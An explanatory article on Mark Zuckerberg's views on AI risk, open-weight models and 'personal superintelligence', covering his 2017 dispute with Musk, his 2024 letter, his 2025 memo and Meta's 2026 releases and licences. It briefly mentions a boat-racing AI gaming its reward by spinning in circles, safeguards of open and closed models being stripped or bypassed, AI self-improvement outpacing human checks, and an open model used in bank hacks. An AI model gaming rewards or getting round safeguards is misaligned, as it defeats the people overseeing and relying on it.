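# Mark Zuckerberg on AI risk, open-source AI and personal superintelligence

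## The 2017 dispute with Elon Musk over AI risk

Mark Zuckerberg founded the social network Facebook in 2004 and still runs its parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta opened an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in 2013, and since mid-2025 a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs has built its most capable models. Zuckerberg has argued since the 2010s that warnings of an AI catastrophe are overblown. He expressed this view in a public quarrel with Elon Musk in July 2017, a letter supporting open-source AI in July 2024, a memo on "personal superintelligence" in July 2025 and an essay in August 2026. By then he was complaining that rival laboratories' talk was filled with doom.

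An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model has open weights if anyone can download those numbers, run the model and modify it, whatever the licence says. Zuckerberg usually calls such models open source, though stricter definitions also require a free licence and information about the training data. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, though people disagree about whose goals those should be. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "Doom" is a dismissive and imprecise word for such predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some people use it to mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment,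 so two people who quote a probability of doom may be estimating different things.

### The exchange of July 2017

Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, started the dispute on 15 July 2017, when he took questions from Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He argued that regulators usually act only after a run of accidents, a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. In his view, society can live with that delay for cars, aircraft or drugs, because a faulty one harms only some people, but AI endangers everybody, so regulating it that late would be too late. He also argued that no company will hold back alone, because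 it would lose to rivals that keep building AI, so only a regulator can slow all of them together.

Musk was less clear about what the regulator should do. In the transcript, he wants it to make companies pause until it is satisfied that AI is safe. GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* also reports him asking for something milder, an agency that would begin by trying to "gain insight" into the threat. By 4 August, the milder version was a headline, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017). The difference matters because Zuckerberg responded to the call to slow down and said little about studying AI.

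Zuckerberg responded on Sunday 23 July 2017, when a viewer asked about Musk's fears during a live Facebook video from his back garden in Palo Alto. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes him at length. Of people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", he said that "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible". He said AI was already helping to diagnose disease and match drugs to patients, and could eliminate car accidents, still one of the top causes of death. He granted that technology can be used for good or bad and that people need to be careful about what they build and how, but he found arguments for slowing AI down "really questionable". He said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and that he did not see how anyone could do that "in good conscience".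 Axios (2017) also quoted him predicting many improvements in people's quality of life within five to ten years.

Musk replied on Twitter early that Tuesday. He wrote that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and added, "His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user suggested that he win over sceptics with strong arguments in a written piece, Musk answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon, according to *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017). Zuckerberg commented again the same day, mentioning a new Facebook AI paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference. Fortune (2017) interpreted this as a retort to Musk's remark about his "limited" understanding.

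Both men had a financial interest in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017) noted that Facebook, which then had 2 billion users, had a team building voice and face recognition, and that Tesla was using AI to improve its cars' self-driving features.

### Earlier remarks, 2014 to 2016

Musk and Zuckerberg had already argued about AI risk in private. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's home on 19 November 2014, to which Zuckerberg invited Musk, two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. The Facebook side tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told the table, according to Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory and was one of the people trying to persuade him. LeCun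 was recalling the remark more than three years later, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the dinner in detail. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project.

Zuckerberg called the danger from AI "far-fetched" in a comment thread in January 2016. He had announced on Facebook that he would build an AI assistant for his home, and followers replied with worries about rogue machines. According to Fortune (2016), he responded that some people "fear-monger" about AI, and that the danger seemed to him much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. He gave no reasons there for thinking it less likely.

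A month later, Zuckerberg told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that machines serve humans by default and that this should continue "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he called Musk's reaction somewhat hysterical, but that is the reporter's paraphrase. He reportedly reasoned that machines will overtake people only if people program them to, since chess computers play well because someone designed them to, not because they just learned it. But on 27 January Google's DeepMind laboratory had unveiled AlphaGo, a system built on self-learning methods that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go. According to Metz, LeCun had said two weeks before the announcement that such a machine was unlikely to exist. Zuckerberg's qualification also concedes more than it seems to, since the people who worried about alignment thought it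 was easy to mess up.

His claims about the technology of the day were better supported. Fortune (2016) reported that in December 2016, writing about the finished home assistant, he said engineers could teach a computer to recognise things from many examples but "still do not know how to take an idea from one domain" and apply it in a quite different one. By then, cars and medicine were his standard examples. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI*, from the same year, reports him saying that self-driving cars use pattern recognition to stay in lane and that AI was becoming able to diagnose skin cancer.

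### The argument from near-term benefits

Put in order, the remarks of 2016 and 2017 make an argument with four steps:

1. People can turn any technology to good or ill, so what matters is care in building and using it.
2. The benefits of AI are close at hand and measurable, above all in medicine and road safety.
3. Slowing AI down delays those benefits, and people die in the meantime.
4. A catastrophe caused by AI is far-fetched.

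Zuckerberg concluded that it is irresponsible to call for a slowdown or to frighten people into wanting one. That conclusion depends on the last step of his argument, which comes from the 2016 comment thread and which he did not defend in the broadcast.

The second step has held up fairly well for cars. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own count, reported by Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, is 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. Crash data for human drivers are easy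 to get, but Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that the equivalent data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through, which weakens the comparison. Waymo's cars also still crash, unlike the cars in the broadcast that "aren't going to have accidents". Still, a two-thirds reduction in crashes after nine years is roughly the sort of benefit Zuckerberg had in mind, and it came within his time frame.

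Musk would not have disputed it. At the governors' meeting he predicted that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years, a bolder forecast than anything Zuckerberg said about cars that month. The two disagreed about systems far more capable than self-driving cars, and crash rates are not evidence of whether people could keep control of those systems.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already answered this line of argument in November 2016. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* was their reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who complained that gloomy predictions ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. They called the complaint nonsense. An engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity, they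 argued, and those benefits are no reason to leave meltdowns unstudied. They saw the danger in deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimising process more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives, even if the machine never turned malevolent.

The first step also has a gap, because a system can do harm when nobody means it to. Metz describes a small case in which OpenAI, which Musk had helped found in 2015, trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it piled up points by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Zuckerberg's advice to be careful how one builds AI covers such cases in principle, but it was an open question whether anyone knew how to be careful enough with a much stronger system.

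The third step has some force all the same. Rules that slowed every kind of AI would delay safer cars along with everything else, and a delay has a price in lives. How much that price should count depends on what the delay buys. Suppose that a delay of *d* years costs *L* lives a year, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill *N* people by an amount Δ*p*. Counting lives alone, the delay is worth having if

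Δ*p* × *N* > *L* × *d*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying AI by one year would lose a million lives in a world of eight billion people. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the probability of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Zuckerberg's examples are evidence about *L*, the lives lost per year of delay. But the dispute depended on Δ*p*, the reduction in the probability of extinction, and on that he offered only the word "far-fetched". He did not use a better defence in 2017, which was that delay might not improve safety at all, because people will learn to control advanced AI mainly by making progress in AI.

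Musk did little better. He told the governors when to expect self-driving cars but not when to expect dangerous AI. He cited his exposure to "the most cutting edge AI" as evidence, which nobody listening could check. His most concrete scenario was a hypothetical AI that, to raise the value of a portfolio of defence stocks, routes an airliner over a war zone and tips off the combatants about an enemy plane. Dafoe and Russell had argued that the case for preparing early does not depend on superintelligence being imminent. That seems right for research, but it is less convincing for the regulator Musk wanted "pronto", which would have the power to make companies pause. How soon the danger might arrive bears directly on whether such a body should exist now.

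### What AI researchers said

Most of the researchers whom reporters called that month sided with Zuckerberg, or at least against Musk. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that Musk's "obsession" was a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the field's main scientific association, accepted in Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* that a few people might reasonably think about superintelligence, but said that Musk's megaphone was distorting the public debate. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that those who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves".

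The AI researchers who criticized Musk disagreed about regulation. Etzioni did not want a new regulator. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating immediately. He wanted them to begin with the problems of the "stupid AI" that already existed: biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, and tech companies' control of personal data. Walsh said he would be immensely worried if giants like Google and Zuckerberg's Facebook had not been broken up in twenty years.

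Brooks's charge was wrong about many people. Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists others in the field who took the risk seriously, including David McAllester, who thought automated machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's Artificial Intelligence Divide* (Burch, 2017) quotes a different reason for calm from Sameer Singh, a machine-learning researcher at Irvine, who said researchers would not be in the field if they expected it to lead to doom. Their presence may reflect who chooses to go into AI as much as how serious the risk is.

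Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion on AI risk than quotations. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, which got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent gave a 25% chance to a good outcome and 20% to an extremely good one, against 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one such as human extinction. Some 48% wanted society to give more priority to research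 on minimising the risks, and 12% wanted less.

Zuckerberg could have cited those figures as grounds for his optimism, but they do not justify the term "far-fetched". They are also hard to reconcile with Etzioni's 2018 statement, reported by Metz, that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. They do not show support for Musk's remedy either, because the survey had no question about regulation.

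Walsh had told Discover that the problem needed no immediate attention, because most of the 300 researchers in his own survey expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years. The inference is shaky. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance of such machines within 45 years, but also a 10% chance within nine. In a later series of surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

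Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought the threat had not yet arrived and that the time to prepare was before it did. Zuckerberg had by then conceded a narrower point. When he testified to Congress that April about Facebook's handling of data and misinformation, he said that many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and that this would be a central question for the next decade and beyond.

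## The 2024 letter in favour of open-source AI

Meta gave LLaMA, a large language model, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights online. That July, Meta let the public download Llama 2 and use it commercially, with some restrictions. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Llama 2 the first open model to come close to the most capable models of the time. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, on 23 July 2024, and Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" the same day.

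Zuckerberg began the letter with the history of operating systems. The big computer companies once each had their own closed version of Unix, and few people expected anything else to match them. Linux, whose code anyone may read and change, became popular at first because it was cheap and flexible. Later, in his account, it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix. He expected AI to develop the same way. He conceded that Llama 2 had only matched an older generation of models, but wrote that Llama 3 competed with the best. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

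One weakness of the comparison with Linux is that nobody can read a model's 405 billion numbers the way a programmer can read the Linux code, find a fault and send in a correction for everyone to use. Zuckerberg had acknowledged the general problem to Congress in 2018. Outsiders can adapt their own copies of a model, but the next generation still comes from whichever company pays for the next big training run.

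### What developers and Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg argued that an open model would let developers train a version on their own data, keep sensitive information on their own machines and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the terms. He also said it would save them money, putting the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B at roughly half that of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own motives. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build on the iPhone, a complaint Entrepreneur covered in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He didn't want a rival to have the same control over Meta in AI. Meta also didn't sell access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue, whereas a company like OpenAI would have been giving away its main product.

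Meta also hoped to profit from other people's improvements. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply. Meta had already benefited in this way from publishing the designs of its servers and data centres, because suppliers standardised on them and prices fell.

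These are good reasons, but they would weaken if Meta took a clear lead, started selling model access or found that outsiders contributed little. Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would still give away a safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said.

### The safety argument

Zuckerberg claimed in the letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. He divided the possible harms into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harms range from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues some goal to humanity's detriment. He put most worries about AI in this category, including most of the catastrophic ones, and argued that openness reduces these risks because more people can examine the systems.

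That is a brief answer to the fears Musk raised in 2017, and the evidence for it is mixed. Outside scrutiny does help, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on alignment and on the inner workings of models needs direct access to the weights. But they also warn that people who adapt a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to products built on it, whose makers may never install a fix. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, co-wrote the framework and has an interest in that judgement. Even if the judgement is right, it implies only that open models are no worse than closed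 ones on loss of control, whereas Zuckerberg had claimed they were better.

He spent longer on intentional harm. He wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick web search would. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms. But if everyone has models of a similar generation, he argued, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check small attackers. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch attackers who use weaker ones. In 2026 he expanded this idea into a general theory of safety.

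Superior computing power wouldn't protect against a state like China, which has plenty of its own. Zuckerberg argued that keeping weights secret wouldn't work either, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, most technology companies are poorly protected against it, and a model fits on a thumb drive. (Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the drive would have to be a large one.) He concluded that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups and universities would not.

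The theft argument has some force when applied to states, but it doesn't justify giving the same models to criminals, because a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. For small attackers, the case for open release therefore depends entirely on the claim that the side with more computing power wins, which is doubtful outside a setting like Facebook. Meta can see and delete every post on its own network, but a government can't see what runs on a private computer, and a hospital can't patch its software overnight, no matter how many chips the state owns.

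*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Patel had made much the same point in April 2024, when he asked, "What if bioweapons aren't like that?" Zuckerberg replied that he didn't know that everything in the world was like software security, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had AI to balance him. Three months later he made the claim in the letter without that reservation.

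### The condition on release

Zuckerberg also told Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built. He said Meta would not release a model if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract, but said that whether Meta could mitigate a model's behaviour mattered more than the behaviour itself.

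Patel objected that with open weights, people can undo the mitigation. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue. The concession makes his test much stricter than he seems to have intended. If people can remove safeguards after release, Meta can't count them as mitigation, and it should release a model only if the model would be tolerable without them. Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion, and turned to the opposite danger, that a hostile government or an untrustworthy company might have far stronger AI than everyone else, which he said worried him more.

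The letter does not include the condition, so it reads as more categorical than Zuckerberg's actual position. The condition was more than a passing remark, since a year after the letter he said that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful*).

### The dispute over releasing weights

Safety researchers object that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove the safeguards. Defenders of open models reply that closed models aren't secure either. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. This narrows the difference in security between open and closed models, but a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and strengthen its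 defences afterwards. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the developer of an open model can no longer see how people use it.

The positive case for openness is broader than Zuckerberg's. *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), from New America's Open Technology Institute, argues that open models can benefit public safety, competition and research. Hospitals and other organisations can run them without sending records elsewhere, and speakers of less common languages can adapt models that big companies have little reason to adapt for them.

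A week after the letter, on 30 July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report that took the same side, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, the NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

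The NTIA's report supported Meta's freedom to release Llama 3.1, but it did not show that open models are safer. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency admitting that it offered "relatively little insight" into future models. Waiting for evidence is also a problem because, while a closed model's developer may notice and report misuse, there may be nobody in a position to notice misuse of an open model. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety.

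### Whether Llama is open source

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, because Meta restricted how people could use it, as Entrepreneur noted. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and a separate policy banned certain uses. Meta kept both restrictions for Llama 3.1 and did not publish the model's training data.

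Meta's defenders can reply that the user threshold affects only a few giant companies, and that almost everyone else still gets the benefits described in the letter. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, deals with the problem by distinguishing "open weight" models from "fully open" ones, whose licences are approved by the Open Source Initiative.

The licence matters little for safety, since criminals will ignore it. It matters more for the letter's comparison with Linux and its promise of independence. No company can add restrictions to the next version of Linux, but Meta could add them to the next Llama, and users with products built on the old one would have to accept the new terms or keep using the old version.

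### How the forecasts have fared

Llama did not become the most advanced family of models in 2025. Llama 4, which Meta released that April, fell well short. Open models in general have stayed close behind the best closed ones without overtaking them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

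| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

By this measure Zuckerberg was roughly right to call Llama 3.1 405B a frontier-level model. But the best open model of late 2026 was almost as far behind at its release as Llama had been in 2024, so the gap has hardly closed. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". The true gap may be wider because, as Raschka cautions, companies may reach these scores earlier with models they keep private.

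On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Zuckerberg had warned that forcing American companies to keep their models closed would increase the chance that the US did not lead at all. Chinese companies took the lead in open models even though nobody imposed such a requirement.

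His case to developers has held up better, though Chinese companies have been the ones to benefit. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which the companies had chosen because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models closely matches what Zuckerberg had promised users of Llama. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of the models on servers in the US, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that it has paid Alibaba nothing.

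The committees nevertheless call this use a security risk, comparing it with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove. The comparison is weaker for data security, since the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the danger of sending user data to China. Dependence is a more plausible worry. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Llama's did. A company can therefore keep using an open-weight model it already has, but has no guarantee of access to the next one.

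The committees also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American closed models and copy the models' abilities. This partly supports Zuckerberg's theft argument, although he had predicted theft of the weights themselves. If the committees are right, keeping weights secret slows a rival down less than it seems to.

Zuckerberg's forecast that governments would come to support open-source AI was partly right, but support in Washington now depends a good deal on who makes the models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

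The safety forecast has fared worst in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that recent open models perform about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. According to The Decoder, the institute warns that this leaves defenders less time to prepare. In an example the committees give, an American developer found in September 2026 that an open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months before.

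Much of the protection in 2026 came from defenders being able to use the strongest closed models a few months before attackers had anything similar. Under Zuckerberg's plan, the best models would have been open from the start, so defenders would have lost that head start and relied on computing power alone. A series of break-ins in South Korea suggests how that might go. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks with a hacking tool that ran on an open DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the committees. The banks presumably had far more resources than the attacker, and they were the kind of large institutions that Zuckerberg had expected to keep small attackers in check. But this is only one case, and a closed model might have worked as well for the attacker.

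Moonshot has tried a precaution that Zuckerberg mentioned to Patel, keeping certain knowledge out of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the new model was much better at hacking even after the cuts.

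Moonshot said it aimed not to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7%. This is a version of Zuckerberg's test of whether a model adds to what an attacker can already get, but with other open models as the baseline instead of a web search. But this version becomes more permissive with every release. If each developer compares its model only with what is already available, open models could become far more dangerous than they were in 2024 without any single release looking dangerous.

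## The 2025 memo on personal superintelligence and what Meta has released since

Meta's release of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 hurt its standing with developers. The company had advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked far lower. Meta then postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

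Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI labs, and hired its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed Wang in 2026, puts the deal at $14 billion. On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would be Meta's chief AI officer and lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). A month later he published a memo explaining what the division was for.

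### What Zuckerberg argued

Zuckerberg opened his memo *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a process in which each generation of AI systems helps build the next. Many people who worry about existential risk fear this process because AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to check them. Zuckerberg presented the self-improvement at Meta as good news and gave no examples of it.

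Nine months later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covered the first model from MSL. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, Muse Spark scored 15.8, against 52.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although Meta suspected that Claude had recalled some winning solutions. Meta judged its model too limited for the sustained research that could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it. That fits Zuckerberg's word "slow", and it also suggests that Meta's own systems were not the best evidence that superintelligence was near.

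Most of the memo is about who should direct superintelligence. Zuckerberg wrote that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology has since freed most people to choose their own pursuits. He wanted AI to continue that trend by giving everyone a personal superintelligence, an agent that helps its users achieve their own goals. By contrast, he wrote, unnamed "others in the industry" want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output".

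The contrast is weaker than it looks, because an employer who directs a superintelligent agent to cut costs will automate jobs without any central plan. Giving everyone an agent changes who gives the instructions, but it does not ensure an income for people whose labour nobody needs. Zuckerberg could reply that a person with such an agent might not need an employer. He did not make that case in the memo, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* complained that he had not explained how the technology would help humanity.

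It is also unclear how much control users would have. Zuckerberg expected the agent to know its user "deeply", partly through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He planned to deliver it through Meta's products, and Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Whoever runs the model decides what it remembers, recommends and refuses to do. Users can change all of that if they download open weights, but with a closed model in Meta's app they have only the settings Meta provides. Zuckerberg's ideal of personal control is therefore a reason to release weights, yet in this memo he became more cautious about releasing them.

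### The change in wording

Zuckerberg wrote in the memo that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he did not name, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Safety had become a possible reason to limit openness. A year earlier, in a passage of his 2024 letter that Nolan sets beside the memo, he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would help people deploy AI more safely.

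SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) concluded that Zuckerberg would keep superintelligence proprietary. That goes further than his memo, which did not commit Meta to either releasing or withholding it. On the company's earnings call the same day, he said his thinking had not particularly changed, because Meta had always released some models and kept others. He is right that the caution was not new, since he had told Patel in April 2024 that he might withhold a model if its capabilities had changed qualitatively.

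But on the call he also gave a reason unrelated to safety. He said some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and Meta had to ask whether releasing them would mainly help its competitors. He mentioned the safety concerns separately. Zuckerberg himself therefore gave both of the explanations that people have since offered for Meta's closed models.

### The releases of 2026

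MSL's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. The public could use Muse Spark in Meta's apps, and a few selected developers got access through an API, which let their software send requests to the model on Meta's servers.

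In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing some open models. Meta released one at the same time, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported, but it was a small one. The main releases of the year were these:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Meta's apps; private API preview |
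| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed | Meta's apps; API for outside developers |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, 30 billion parameters | Download |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at release | Through Meta |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | API and subscription |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, 816 billion parameters | Download, or through other companies' services |

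Muse Spark Open is older than its release date suggests. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Meta had already released version 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish its weights. Because the open model performed worse than version 1.3, some observers thought safety training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it more likely that Meta had added safety training to version 1.2, lowering its score on a common index by about one point.

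It is still a large and capable model, with 816 billion parameters. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, so it runs much faster than its size implies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American open model, by some margin, but ranked it behind two Chinese ones, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had taken the lead among American open models.

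The new Muse Model License requires more companies to seek Meta's agreement than Llama's licence did. Llama's user threshold affected only a few very large companies. Under the new licence, as Lambert summarises it, any company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Thousands of companies earn more than that, which is $240 million a year. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for free, would have to negotiate with Meta before putting Muse Spark Open in a product.

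Companies must also display the words "Built with Muse" and keep to a list of permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. The licence allows internal research and internal applications, and Lambert expects many users to ignore the other terms. But a large company with lawyers probably can't, and Zuckerberg had promised companies like that independence from their suppliers.

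### The rules for deciding on a release

Meta first published rules for dangerous models in February 2025, five months before the memo. Its Frontier AI Framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk.

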